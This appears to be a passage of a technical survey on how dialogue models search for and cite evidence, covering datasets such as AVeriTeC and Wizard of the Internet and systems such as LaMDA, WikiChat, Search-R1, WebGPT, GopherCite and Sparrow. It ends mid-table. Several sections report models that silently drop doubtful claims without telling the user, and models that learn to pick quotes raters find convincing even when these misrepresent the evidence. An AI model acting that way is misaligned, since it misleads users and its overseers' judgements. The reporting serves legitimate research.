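*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) is a collection of 4,568 claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. Annotators broke each claim into questions and answered them from the web. The instructions told them to avoid leading questions such as "is it true that" followed by the claim. For a claim about the percentage of immigrants in the United States in 2017, they could instead ask for the country's population that year and the number of immigrants.

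Schlichtkrull and colleagues compared the annotators' questions with questions from a language model on 20 of the claims. Searching with the claim and the model's questions found useful evidence for 9 claims, while the annotators' questions would have found it for 16. Better wording explains only part of this difference, because the annotators had read a fact-checker's article on each claim and knew what to look for.

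A query can also be worded skeptically. The prompt used to generate the model's questions presented the claim as outrageous and asked what critics would want to know. Schlichtkrull and colleagues found this hostile framing crucial for reaching useful pages that a search for the claim itself had missed. A crowdworker checking the bridge could likewise follow the neutral query with one about construction delays.

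### What other collections stored

Two collections of conversations from Facebook's AI researchers also record the evidence behind each reply. In both, a crowdworker playing the "wizard" can consult sources while chatting with an "apprentice" who cannot. *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018) limited the sources to Wikipedia. *Internet-Augmented Dialogue Generation* (Komeili, Shuster and Weston, 2021), which introduced the Wizard of the Internet collection, let wizards search the whole web. Wizards look for information before they write, whereas LaMDA's crowdworkers check an existing draft.

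| Collected by | Size | Who wrote the queries | Evidence stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinan and colleagues | 22,311 conversations, 201,999 turns | Nobody (software retrieved the articles) | One sentence per reply, or "no sentence used" |
| Komeili and colleagues | 9,633 conversations, 93,665 turns, 48,375 searches | The wizard | Queries and the sentences the wizard clicked |
| Thoppilan and colleagues | 4,000 conversations, 40,000 turns | The crowdworker | Queries, snippets, rewritten responses and URLs |
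| Schlichtkrull and colleagues | 4,568 claims, about 2.6 questions each | The annotator | Questions, answers, URLs, archived pages, a verdict and its justification |

Before each reply in Wizard of Wikipedia, a crowdworker playing the "wizard" sees about 61 sentences that software has picked from Wikipedia, and clicks the most relevant one. Wizards chose "no sentence used" 6.2% of the time. They never write a search query, so a model can't learn from the dataset how a person would phrase one.

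A reader can compare each reply with its stored source sentences. In one conversation, the source explains that bacon ice cream is made by adding bacon to egg custard and freezing the mixture. The wizard describes it as ice cream "where they add bacon and even egg custard to the freezing mixture", which gets the recipe wrong. Rashkin and colleagues used these stored sentences to score the human replies.

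Dinan and colleagues also tested how much the chosen sentence helps a model. They measured the word overlap between the model's reply and the wizard's as an F1 score out of 100. On topics that had appeared in training, a model with no evidence scored 17.8, and the best model given the sentence the wizard had chosen scored 35.5. The best model that had to choose a sentence itself scored 18.9, so most of the benefit depended on having the right sentence.

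In Wizard of the Internet, the wizard types queries and can click several sentences. Wizards searched on 84.8% of their turns, usually with a single query, and used the results about 80% of the time. The records don't fully reproduce what the wizard saw, because the software ran every query twice, once with the word "news" added, and put the news results at the top.

Komeili and colleagues trained versions of the language model BART-Large with different amounts of this evidence. One column of the table shows perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the wizard's actual reply. The other two show F1 scores for shared words.

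| What the model received | Perplexity | Overlap with the wizard's reply | Overlap with the clicked sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 17.4 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Conversation and pages from its own searches | 16.4 | 17.9 | 6.9 |
| Conversation and pages from the wizard's searches | 13.8 | 18.1 | 7.5 |
| Conversation and the clicked sentences | 10.6 | 25.4 | 23.1 |

The wizard's pages helped the model more than its own pages did, and the sentences the wizard clicked helped most. Some of this gain is unrelated to accuracy, because the sentences also reveal which subject the wizard was about to raise. A model could score poorly here for making a different but equally true remark.

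Training on human searches can also hurt a model's performance when it has to search for itself. Komeili and colleagues trained a model on pages from the wizards' searches. Its overlap with the wizards' replies was 20.0 when it was given the wizards' pages but 14.1 when it ran its own searches, compared with 17.9 for the model trained on results from generated queries. It apparently depended on better results than its own queries produced. LaMDA's shared interface removes differences between the tools, but it can't ensure that the model's queries are as good as a crowdworker's.

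In live conversations, crowdworkers marked 5.3% of the searching model's replies (about 40) as factually incorrect, compared with 7.1% (about 54) for the model without search. This difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. They judged 46.5% of the searching model's replies knowledgeable, compared with 38.6% for the model without search, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

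Komeili and colleagues could also use the model's search record to tell whether a failure came from a poor query or from misreading the results. In one conversation, the model never found a music venue because it left the venue's name out of its query. In another, it had relevant pages but wrongly credited Bruno Mars with work on the song "Bodak Yellow".

**AVeriTeC** comes closest to the complete record for the bridge. Each answer needs a source, and the developers saved the source pages in the Internet Archive in case they disappeared. The search tool was meant to show only pages published before the claim, but it sometimes got the dates wrong. Annotators could stop once they had enough evidence for a verdict, or after ten minutes without finding it. They also kept the questions they couldn't answer, about 4% of all questions.

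Schlichtkrull and colleagues then tested whether the record was sufficient. Another annotator saw only the claim, its details (such as speaker and date), and the questions and answers, and gave a verdict without knowing the earlier one. If the two verdicts differed, new annotators revised the evidence and repeated the test, and the developers dropped the claim if the disagreement persisted. About 27% of the claims in the final collection needed this second round, typically because the first annotator had forgotten to record evidence they used or had thought the evidence was stronger than it was. For LaMDA, queries and rewrites were also labelled correct or incorrect, but Thoppilan and colleagues describe no comparable test of whether a crowdworker's record justifies the rewrite.

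Two annotators can research the same claim well and record very different questions and answers. When Schlichtkrull and colleagues had new annotators research 100 claims again, agreement on the verdicts had a kappa of 0.619 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the wording of the questions and answers overlapped little. To check a claim about alcohol consumption in South Africa, for example, one annotator might look up the country's rank in Africa and another the average consumption per person. If a developer marked a model's query as wrong because it differed from the crowdworker's, they would reject many useful searches.

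The recorded evidence also improved automated verdicts. Schlichtkrull and colleagues trained a small model to give one of four verdicts, such as "supported" or "refuted". Its F1 score, averaged across the four verdicts, was 0.17 without evidence, 0.23 with evidence that software had retrieved, and 0.49 with the annotators' evidence.

More capable models still benefit from evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, without evidence, gave the right verdict on 53.2% of 500 AVeriTeC claims. Answering "refuted" every time would have scored 61%, because fact-checkers mostly choose false claims to check. InFact, a system that combines GPT-4o with a store of about 1,000 web articles per claim, reached 72.4%, though its other components may account for some of the gain.

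When Schlichtkrull and colleagues asked ChatGPT about the vitamins in dandelion greens, it gave the right verdict but cited a statement that the US Department of Agriculture had never made. ChatGPT had no search tool in this test, so it generated the evidence along with the verdict. An audit trail has to store what a search returned, because an explanation written afterwards may describe a source that doesn't exist.

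Records as detailed as AVeriTeC's are expensive. Schlichtkrull and colleagues paid €40,835 for the annotation, or about €9 for each claim they kept. At that rate, annotating one claim in each of LaMDA's 40,000 turns would have cost about €360,000.

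## How a model learns to search and correct its own draft

LaMDA's developers used the crowdworkers' queries and rewrites as examples for the model to imitate. After fine-tuning, LaMDA drafts a reply, looks for evidence about it and sends the user a revised version. Other systems search before they write, or check a draft one claim at a time. Since 2025, researchers have also trained models to search without showing them any human examples.

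### LaMDA's loop

A single model does both the drafting, under the name "Base", and the checking, under the name "Research". Thoppilan and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Base reads the conversation and writes a draft, which the user doesn't see.
2. Research reads the conversation and the draft, and outputs a line that begins with either "TS" (for toolset) or "User".
3. If the line begins with "TS", the software sends the rest of it to the tools as a query, adds the query and the result to Research's input, and goes back to step 2.
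4. If the line begins with "User", the software shows the rest of it to the user and the loop ends.

The model can make any number of queries up to a maximum, which prevents an endless loop. In the published example, the maximum is four. The model learns when to search and what to look for entirely through fine-tuning, with no hand-written rules.

Every query goes to the same three tools that the crowdworkers used, so the model doesn't have to choose one. It does have to phrase the query so that the right tool can parse it. For example, the calculator returns "7856" for "135+7721", and the translator returns "Bonjour" for "hello in French".

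Fine-tuning teaches Research two tasks. The first is to turn a draft into a search query, and the second is to turn a search result into either a corrected reply or another query.

| Task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First | Conversation + "He is 31 years old right now" | "TS, Rafael Nadal's age" |
| Second | Conversation + draft + query + "Rafael Nadal / Age / 35" | "User, He is 35 years old right now" |
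| Second, if the model needs to know more | The same | "TS, Rafael Nadal's favorite song" |

### A false claim about Miró

In one conversation, a user asks what LaMDA thinks of Rosalie Gascoigne's sculptures. LaMDA's draft praises them, expresses a preference for her later work, and adds that she was one of the artists who inspired Miró. Thoppilan and colleagues point out that Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, while Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s.

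Research sends the query "Miró and Gascoigne". The top result, from an Australian gallery's website, describes Gascoigne as an inspiration to people who find their calling late in life. Research then repeats the query and gets the second-ranked snippet, from the same page. According to this snippet, she practised Japanese flower arrangement before she turned to sculpture. LaMDA then sends the user a reply with a comment that her life course is inspiring, a question about whether they knew about the flower arrangement, and a link to the page.

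Neither snippet mentions Miró, so the search didn't refute the claim. The model replaced it with one it could support, without telling the user that anything was doubtful. In casual conversation this does no harm, because the user never saw the draft. But a user who had asked whether Gascoigne influenced Miró would need to know that the search had found no evidence, and a remark about flower arrangement wouldn't answer the question. The crowdworkers were asked to rewrite statements to include well-sourced claims, which did little to teach the model to express doubt.

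The loop can also miss a false claim altogether. When a user asks when Yuri Gagarin landed on the Moon, LaMDA replies that there is no evidence he ever did, and repeats the correction when the user asks again. Two turns later, the user asks what Gagarin collected in space, and LaMDA says he brought back rock samples from the Moon.

LaMDA can also get arithmetic wrong, even though it has a calculator. It correctly adds two large numbers when a user types them as a sum. But when the user asks how many of 184,624 apples are left after giving away 18,371, it answers 164,292 instead of 166,253. When the user rephrases the question slightly, it answers 6 and links to a homework site. The query "184624-18371" would presumably have produced the right answer, but the model had to work out that the question called for that query.

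### How much the search helped

Thoppilan and colleagues tested LaMDA on 784 conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. Each version of the model wrote the next reply in each conversation, and three crowdworkers rated each reply, with the majority deciding. By these ratings, the full model scored 73.2% for groundedness and 65% for citation accuracy.

The table compares models of different sizes at different stages of training. The last column is informativeness divided by groundedness, which is the share of replies that make an external claim.

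| Version | Parameters | Groundedness | Informativeness | Replies with external claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 2 billion | 45.0% | 29.2% | 65% |
| Pretrained only | 8 billion | 47.1% | 29.5% | 63% |
| Pretrained only | 137 billion | 57.9% | 41.3% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned for quality and safety, no search | 137 billion | 67.9% | 50.5% | 74% |
| Full LaMDA | 2 billion | 53.0% | 41.8% | 79% |
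| Full LaMDA | 8 billion | 64.6% | 50.2% | 78% |
| Full LaMDA | 137 billion | 73.2% | 62.3% | 85% |

Larger models did better with or without fine-tuning, perhaps because they can memorise more uncommon facts. Fine-tuning could make up for a smaller size, since the full LaMDA with 8 billion parameters scored higher than the pretrained model with 137 billion.

At the largest size, groundedness rose by 15.3 points between the pretrained model and the full LaMDA, and 10 of those points came before the model had learned to search. The earlier fine-tuning taught it to discard replies that it rated unsafe and to rank the others by

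3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that a reply deserves that label. Crowdworkers had to label a reply as not sensible if anything in it seemed factually wrong, and the safety rules covered some misinformation. This may explain why groundedness improved without any search.

Groundedness alone understates what search added. The percentages imply that, of the 784 replies, the model without search gave about 396 with supported claims and 187 with unsupported ones, while the full LaMDA gave about 488 and 179. Search added some 90 supported replies but barely reduced the number of unsupported ones, because the model also made external claims more often.

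LaMDA's replies were more informative than those of crowdworkers who answered the same kind of conversation without search tools, but far less grounded and informative than those of crowdworkers who had the tools. Thoppilan and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers may be a weak baseline, since they had little training and no incentive to write especially good replies.

LaMDA also improved when it played Mount Everest. Crowdworkers rated 65% of its replies helpful, meaning both correct and useful, compared with 18% for the pretrained model in the same role. But about 30% of its replies contained untraceable facts, compared with about 23% in the main test, so the loop seems to have worked no better in a role devoted to teaching facts. When LaMDA played a music recommender, about 7% of its replies contained a broken link.

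### Searching before writing

A model can also look for information before it writes anything. Shuster, Komeili and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models that Seek for Knowledge*, present SeeKeR, a dialogue model from Facebook that uses the same 2.7 billion parameters for three steps:

1. It writes a search query based on the conversation.
2. It reads the top five pages that the search engine returns and copies out the most relevant phrases or sentences.
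3. It writes a reply from the conversation and the copied text.

The second step addresses a weakness of BlenderBot 2, an earlier Facebook model that wrote its reply directly from several pages at once. BlenderBot 2 sometimes combined facts from different pages into a false statement, or ignored the pages and wrote something generic. SeeKeR has less opportunity to invent facts while copying, but it can still choose the wrong passage or distort it in the reply.

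SeeKeR learned to write search queries by training on the wizards' searches in Wizard of the Internet. Its successor, BlenderBot 3 (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), which has up to 175 billion parameters, also learned to decide whether to search. It bases this decision on the latest turn of the conversation, and if it searches, it then follows SeeKeR's steps. It makes a similar decision about whether to consult its memory of what the user has said.

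The developers took training examples for the search decision from existing datasets. They labeled quiz questions as needing a search, along with turns where a human wizard had used a source. For small talk, they used the rule of thumb that the model should search if the text mentions an entity, such as a person or a place.

BlenderBot 3 decides whether to search before it drafts a reply. If a user writes "I'm bored, tell me something", nothing in the message needs checking, but the reply might contain claims that do. LaMDA decides after drafting, so it can check a doubtful claim that the user's message gave no reason to expect.

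Crowdworkers evaluated both systems by holding 100 short conversations with each model and marking about 800 of its replies. The table shows the percentages of replies they marked as knowledgeable and as factually incorrect in each study. BlenderBot 1 does not use search.

| Model | Knowledgeable, SeeKeR study | Incorrect, SeeKeR study | Knowledgeable, BlenderBot 3 study | Incorrect, BlenderBot 3 study |
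|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 1 | 36.2% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 5.1% |
| BlenderBot 2 | 27.9% | 4.2% | 22.9% | 3.1% |
| SeeKeR | 46.5% | 3.9% | 41.0% | 3.8% |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion parameters | – | – | 46.3% | 3.3% |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion parameters | – | – | 46.4% | 2.1% |

BlenderBot 1's knowledge score fell from 36.2% to 14.7% between two studies with the same design, so scores are mainly useful for comparing models within a study. In both studies, SeeKeR was knowledgeable more often than BlenderBot 2 and made errors at a similar rate. The largest BlenderBot 3 made significantly fewer errors than SeeKeR. These error rates look much lower than LaMDA's, but LaMDA's count unsupported claims, which may be true, and the crowdworkers who judged the other models can overlook mistakes during a conversation.

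Producing a reply in separate steps makes it easier to see where it went wrong. In another test, crowdworkers asked the models for help with tasks such as finding information. They rated 64.8% of BlenderBot 3's replies good, compared with 49.3% of SeeKeR's. They blamed the query for problems in 7.5% of BlenderBot 3's replies, the search results in 11.6%, and the final wording in 8.2%.

Knowing which step failed also helps with training. Training SeeKeR on crowdworkers' corrections to its final replies raised the share of good replies from 49.3% to 52.2%, while training it on corrections to the step that had failed raised the share to 56.7%. Users of BlenderBot 3 can also click on a reply to see the search query, the chosen page and the text taken from that page.

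Search doesn't necessarily make a model more truthful. Shuster and colleagues asked BlenderBot 3 and InstructGPT, an OpenAI model without search, about topics in the news. Raters found BlenderBot 3 more current in 82% of comparisons and more specific in 76%, but more truthful in only 51%. InstructGPT often replied that it had no information about a topic, which avoided errors. BlenderBot 3 tended to copy from its search results, even when they were wrong or out of date.

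### Combining a search with a checked draft

Drafting first lets developers add search to a model that already converses well. Fine-tuning LaMDA for groundedness left sensibleness almost unchanged (92.8% before and 92.3% after) and slightly improved safety. But the draft determines what the model searches for, so if a user asks about last week's election, a model with old training data may draft nothing worth checking.

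A model that searches before replying can find recent news, but its reply depends on the search results. If they contain nothing relevant, the model may invent facts. Neither SeeKeR nor BlenderBot 3 checks the finished reply against the evidence.

Semnani, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *WikiChat*, combine the two approaches. Their chatbot uses an existing language model, such as GPT-4, and gives it written instructions and a few examples for each of seven stages:

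1. Write a query for Wikipedia, and label it "recent", with a particular year, or "none" if time doesn't matter.
2. Summarise the relevant parts of the retrieved passages as bullet points.
3. Separately, draft a reply from the model's own knowledge.
4. Split the draft into atomic claims, replacing pronouns and phrases such as "last year" so that each claim makes sense alone.
5. Retrieve two passages for each claim, decide whether they support it, refute it or leave it open, and keep only supported claims.
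6. Write a new reply from the bullet points and the surviving claims.
7. Score this reply for relevance, naturalness, repetition and correct use of time, and revise it.

If the first five stages produce nothing usable, WikiChat replies that it isn't sure. Otherwise it drops failed claims without telling the user, as LaMDA did with the claim about Miró.

To test it, Semnani and colleagues had GPT-4 play a curious user and chat about 20 popular topics, 20 obscure ones and 20 recent ones. Three crowdworkers then compared each claim in the chatbots' replies with passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of claims that Wikipedia supported.

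| Topics | GPT-4 alone | WikiChat with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Popular | 94.9% | 98.8% |
| Obscure | 56.0% | 94.6% |
| Recent | 47.5% | 98.5% |
| All | 66.1% | 97.3% |

In a smaller study, 40 people each chatted with either WikiChat or GPT-4 about a recent topic of their choice. Wikipedia supported 97.9% of WikiChat's claims and 42.9% of GPT-4's. Some people who praised GPT-4 hadn't noticed that it gave them false answers. Six WikiChat users complained that it hadn't answered some of their requests directly, and Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia lacked the information.

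These percentages measure groundedness, the share of a chatbot's claims that Wikipedia supports, although Semnani and colleagues call them factual accuracy. A true claim that Wikipedia omits therefore counts against a chatbot. The comparison also favours WikiChat, because GPT-4 had no search tool and its training data ended before the recent topics.

Atlas, which retrieves passages and then writes, is a better test of whether the extra stages help. It had access to the same copy of Wikipedia, which supported 88.8% of its claims. But it made only 1.4 claims per reply, compared with WikiChat's 3.6, and GPT-4 rated its replies much lower for relevance (3.6 versus 4.9 out of 5). Atlas uses a different language model, so the order of the steps can't explain the whole difference.

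About 27% of the claims in WikiChat's final replies came from checked drafts, and the rest came from the initial search. The check removed about a third of the drafts' claims across the versions of WikiChat, and more on obscure and recent topics.

Converting WikiChat's per-claim score of 97.3% to whole replies makes it easier to compare with LaMDA's. If errors were independent, a reply with 3.6 claims would have about a 91% chance (0.973^3.6) of being fully supported. That is well above LaMDA's 73.2%, though WikiChat used a newer language model and was tested on different topics.

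The extra stages made WikiChat slow and expensive. A reply took 26.6 seconds on average, compared with 5.8 for GPT-4 alone, and each claim cost 19.6 cents instead of 0.7. Semnani and colleagues therefore recorded 37,499 examples of the stages at work and used them to fine-tune LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The smaller version replied in 7.6 seconds, and Wikipedia supported 91.1% of its claims. Because the training examples came from a larger model, the developers didn't need crowdworkers to demonstrate each step.

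### Learning to search by trial and error

Reinforcement learning removes the need for demonstrations. The model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices that led to a reward more likely. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to search.

Their model receives a question and an instruction to reason before it acts. If it lacks knowledge, it writes a query between two markers, and the software inserts three passages from Wikipedia into the text. The model then reasons again and either searches further or writes its answer between another pair of markers. As with LaMDA, a limit on the number of actions prevents an endless loop. Unlike LaMDA, the model alternates between reasoning and searching until it answers, so it has no draft to correct.

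The reward r is 1 if the final answer exactly matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. Training maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the question and y is everything the model writes, together with the search results. The second term penalises the trained model π for moving too far from the original model π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. The model gets no separate credit for a good query.

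The text y includes Wikipedia passages that the model didn't write, so Jin and colleagues exclude those words from the calculation that updates the model. This way, the model learns from its own choices rather than learning to reproduce Wikipedia. Without the exclusion, the average score fell from 0.431 to 0.343.

They trained the model on two collections of questions and tested it on seven. The table gives the average share of exact matches for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters.

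| Method | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Answer directly, no search | 0.181 |
| Reinforcement learning, no search | 0.276 |
| Search once, then answer | 0.304 |
| Reinforcement learning with search | 0.431 |

The relative gain over a single search was greatest on questions that require several facts. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, a model must learn who the director was before it can write the second query. The score rose from 0.058 to 0.196 on MuSiQue, a collection of such questions, and from 0.585 to 0.638 on the simpler trivia questions of TriviaQA. The model also searched more often as training went on, although nobody had shown it when to search. *ReSearch* (2025) reports a similar method, also without human examples of the reasoning steps, and tests it on questions that require several facts.

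How often a model learns to search depends on the search engine it trains with. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) compares several engines. When the engine returned random passages, the model soon stopped searching. With BM25, which matches keywords, it gradually searched more, and with a stronger engine it settled on a moderate number of searches. A model trained with a poor engine might therefore search too little even after its developers provide a better one.

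LaMDA's training can pass crowdworkers' misconceptions on to the model. Reinforcement learning can avoid this if the reference answers are correct, because the model then gets no reward for repeating a misconception. Suppose the model would otherwise answer that China uses the yen. If a search leads it to answer Japan instead, it gets a reward, so training encourages that search even if three crowdworkers would have thought it unnecessary.

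But an exact-match reward recreates the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues criticise, because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. It also ignores evidence, so a model that answers correctly from its training data gets full marks even if its search was irrelevant. The method needs questions with short, known answers, which a conversation about Gascoigne's sculptures doesn't provide. For open-ended replies, a developer could reward the model for evidence that supports its claims, but someone has to judge that evidence, as human raters did for DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow.

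## Training on raters' judgements of quoted evidence

LaMDA's crowdworkers had to find the evidence themselves, which took time, and the results depended on how well they searched. A developer can instead make the model show its evidence and ask raters only to judge what they see. Their judgements then serve as the reward in further training. OpenAI's WebGPT introduced much of this method, and DeepMind developed it in GopherCite and in the chatbot Sparrow.

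### WebGPT's recorded browsing

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based browser. At each step, the model reads the question, part of a web page and a summary of its progress, then issues a command, such as searching with Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage from the page. The software stores each quote with the page's title and domain. When browsing ends, the model writes its answer from the question and the stored quotes.

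GPT-3 had not been trained to use these commands, so contractors demonstrated them by answering about 6,000 questions with a graphical version of the same browser. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection taken from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The software recorded all the commands, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate them.

Imitation alone is unlikely to produce answers much better than the demonstrators' own. Nakano and colleagues therefore collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which a person saw two answers to the same question, each with its quotes, and said which was better. They used about 16,000 of these to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. The scores predict people's choices by the formula

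P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

so an answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. The best version of WebGPT makes 64 attempts at each question, and the software returns the answer with the highest score. People preferred these answers to those of the model trained only by imitation 68% of the time.

The judges also preferred WebGPT's answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. The Reddit comparison is a poor measure of accuracy because the judges had no quoted evidence to check. Nakano and colleagues had removed WebGPT's quotes, since Reddit answers seldom have any.

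Nakano and colleagues expected raters to judge more accurately and agree more often when they compared a claim with a quote than when they researched the claim themselves, which often takes expertise even with a search engine. But raters also considered whether an answer was coherent and useful, so their preference for an answer didn't show that its quotes supported it.

### GopherCite's verbatim quotes

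Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters directly whether the quoted evidence supported the answer. Their system, GopherCite, is a fine-tuned version of Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. The software uses the user's question, unchanged, as the Google Search query and gives the model long extracts from the resulting pages.

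GopherCite writes its claim, the title of a page and a quote from that page as one string, with percent signs between the parts and a different type of bracket around each. For a question about Scooby-Doo, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quote is a sentence that mentions the characters' "talking Great Dane".

Because the format is fixed, the software can tell when the model has begun a quote. It then uses constrained sampling, which allows only words that continue an exact passage from the page. If the page has "talking Great Dane", the model can't quote it as "talking Labrador". Without this constraint, the fine-tuned model copied its quotes perfectly about 75% of the time. The constraint guarantees that the quoted words appear on the page, but the model can still quote an irrelevant passage.

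The order of the parts matters too. With c for the retrieved pages, the probability of a full response is

P(answer, quote | question, c) = P(answer | question, c) × P(quote | answer, question, c)

The model therefore writes its answer first and then picks a quote to go with it. Menick and colleagues point out that the method does not ensure that the quote is the reason for the answer.

Raters judged each response on two criteria:

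- **Plausible:** the answer would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation.
- **Supported:** the quote is sufficient to convince the rater that the whole answer is true. An answer fails if the rater knows it is false or needs more information.

A response can be supported by its quote without being plausible, and vice versa. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit that does. Its quote contained the same claim, so raters marked the answer as supported, but they marked it as implausible because it explains nothing. When asked on what day the pubs ran dry in a poem about a rugby match, GopherCite gave a plausible date in March 1977, but the quoted verses contained no date.

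Menick and colleagues tested contractors on pairs of answers that the researchers had already compared, and only contractors who made the same choice as the researchers at least 85% of the time could contribute training data. This excludes careless raters but can't correct the researchers' own mistakes. The 85% threshold also applies to agreement about which answer was preferable, rather than about whether the quoted evidence supported an answer.

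Training then went through these steps:

1. Gopher, prompted with a few examples, wrote tens of thousands of answers with quotes. Raters picked out the good ones, which gave about 5,000 examples without any human demonstrations.
2. The developers fine-tuned Gopher on those examples.
3. Raters compared pairs of answers, and a smaller model with 7 billion parameters learned from 33,242 pairs to predict their choices. It also learned to predict whether an answer was both supported and plausible.
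4. Reinforcement learning trained GopherCite to write answers that this reward model scored highly.
5. The developers collected ratings of the new model's answers and repeated the process.

The reward model sees the quote but not the rest of the page, to match what raters see.

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 short factual questions from the Natural Questions collection and 121 requests for explanations from ELI5. The table gives the percentage of answers that raters found both supported and plausible. "Best of 64" means the reward model chose each answer from 64 candidates.

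| Version | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuned, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for ELI5) | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Human answers with human-chosen evidence | 83.5% | – |

The best versions scored 80% and 67%. With so few questions, each figure has a margin of error of about 6 to 8 points, so the order of the two best versions is uncertain. The gain from choosing among many candidates is much larger than the margin of error.

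### Declining to answer

GopherCite also uses the reward model to decide when to abstain. If the best candidate answer scores below a threshold, GopherCite replies "I don't know". Raising the threshold makes it answer fewer questions but get a larger share of them right. When GopherCite declined a little under a third of the questions, the share of its remaining answers that were supported and plausible rose from 80% to 90% on Natural Questions and from 67% to 80% on ELI5.

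These gains cost some good answers. The table applies the percentages to 100 questions from each set, of which the system declines 30.

| | Good answers | Bad answers | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, answers everything | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Natural Questions, declines 30 | 63 | 7 | 30 |
| ELI5, answers everything | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| ELI5, declines 30 | 56 | 14 | 30 |

On Natural Questions, abstaining prevents 13 bad answers but loses 17 good ones, so it is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad answer is at least 1.3 times the benefit of a good one. On ELI5, it prevents 19 bad answers and loses 11 good ones, so the harm needs to be only 0.6 times the benefit. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, these ratios correspond to confidence thresholds of about 57% and 37%.

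The reward model's score was a better basis for deciding which questions to decline than the probability GopherCite assigned to its answer. But the reward model predicts how raters will judge an answer and its quote, so it can't be relied on to reject a false answer that raters would find convincing.

### Sparrow's choice between searching and replying

GopherCite answers single questions and can't handle follow-ups. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presents Sparrow, which extends the method to conversation. Sparrow is based on Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters.

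Sparrow treats a conversation as a script with four roles: the user, the agent, a search query and a search result. The simplest way to decide whether to search is to compare the probabilities the model gives to "search query" and "agent" as the next role. The best version instead prepares replies of both kinds. It writes four replies without evidence and two search queries, takes two results for each query, and writes one reply from each result. It then scores all eight by

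score = e^r / (e^r + e^r̄) × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here r is the reply's score from a reward model trained on raters' preferences, and r̄ is the average of such scores. The first factor estimates how likely people are to prefer the reply to an average one. Each p is the estimated probability that the reply obeys one of n rules, such as a ban on financial advice. The user sees the reply with the highest combined score. If the reply came from a search result, an extract of up to about 500 characters from the page appears beside it.

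Sparrow learned when to search from comparisons in which raters chose between two replies with evidence and two without. To test this, Glaese and colleagues asked raters whether the chatbot should search before showing them any reply. Sparrow's choice matched theirs on about 90% of 631 turns. On 7% of turns, the raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, though in about half of these cases the raters changed their minds after reading the reply. Like LaMDA, Sparrow may therefore have picked up its raters' misconceptions about what needs no source.

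Raters found 78% of Sparrow's replies with evidence both supported and plausible, compared with 61% for a version of Chinchilla that was instructed to search every time but had no further training. Sparrow gave evidence on 84% of the turns where raters thought it necessary. Multiplying 78% by 84% gives a supported and plausible reply on about 66% of those turns, which is a better guide to what a user would experience than either figure alone.

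Glaese and colleagues also checked correctness separately. Raters asked factual questions of their own choice in 100 conversations with Sparrow and 100 with a version that had no search or further training. Some of the paper's authors then judged the claims from general knowledge and outside sources, ignoring the evidence Sparrow had shown. They rated around 80% of Sparrow's answers true or mostly true, a higher share than for the other version. The raters weren't trying to get false answers from Sparrow, and Glaese and colleagues say that anyone who tries can easily find them.

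After each conversation, raters judged how trustworthy the chatbot seemed. They rated Sparrow trustworthy or very trustworthy around 70% of the time, again more often than the version without search. The experiment can't show whether they were responding to better answers, the visible evidence, or both. This matters because Nakano and colleagues warn that citations make answers look more authoritative and may lead users to rely on them too much.

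### Accurate quotes that mislead

A rater who sees only the quote doesn't know what the model left out. A model asked about the fictional Tarn Bridge could accurately quote a tourist site's "Tarn Bridge (1874)" and ignore the council's page, which gives 1881. Menick and colleagues give the example of a study that seems convincing until the reader learns that several others failed to replicate it.

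The developers of all three systems found related problems. Nakano and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure rewards a model for picking references that raters will find convincing, even if these misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They saw an early sign of this in WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether a person who dreams of doing something and makes a wish will succeed, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Sparrow's rules forbade medical advice and stereotypes, but it often found persuasive pages to support medical advice and sometimes found them to support stereotypes.

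Menick and colleagues measured the problem with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. Raters judged the same GopherCite answers twice, first for support and plausibility with the quotes shown, and then for truth without the quotes, using the dataset's lists of correct and incorrect answers. In the table, an answer is "informative" if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question.

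| Model | Supported and plausible | Truthful | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
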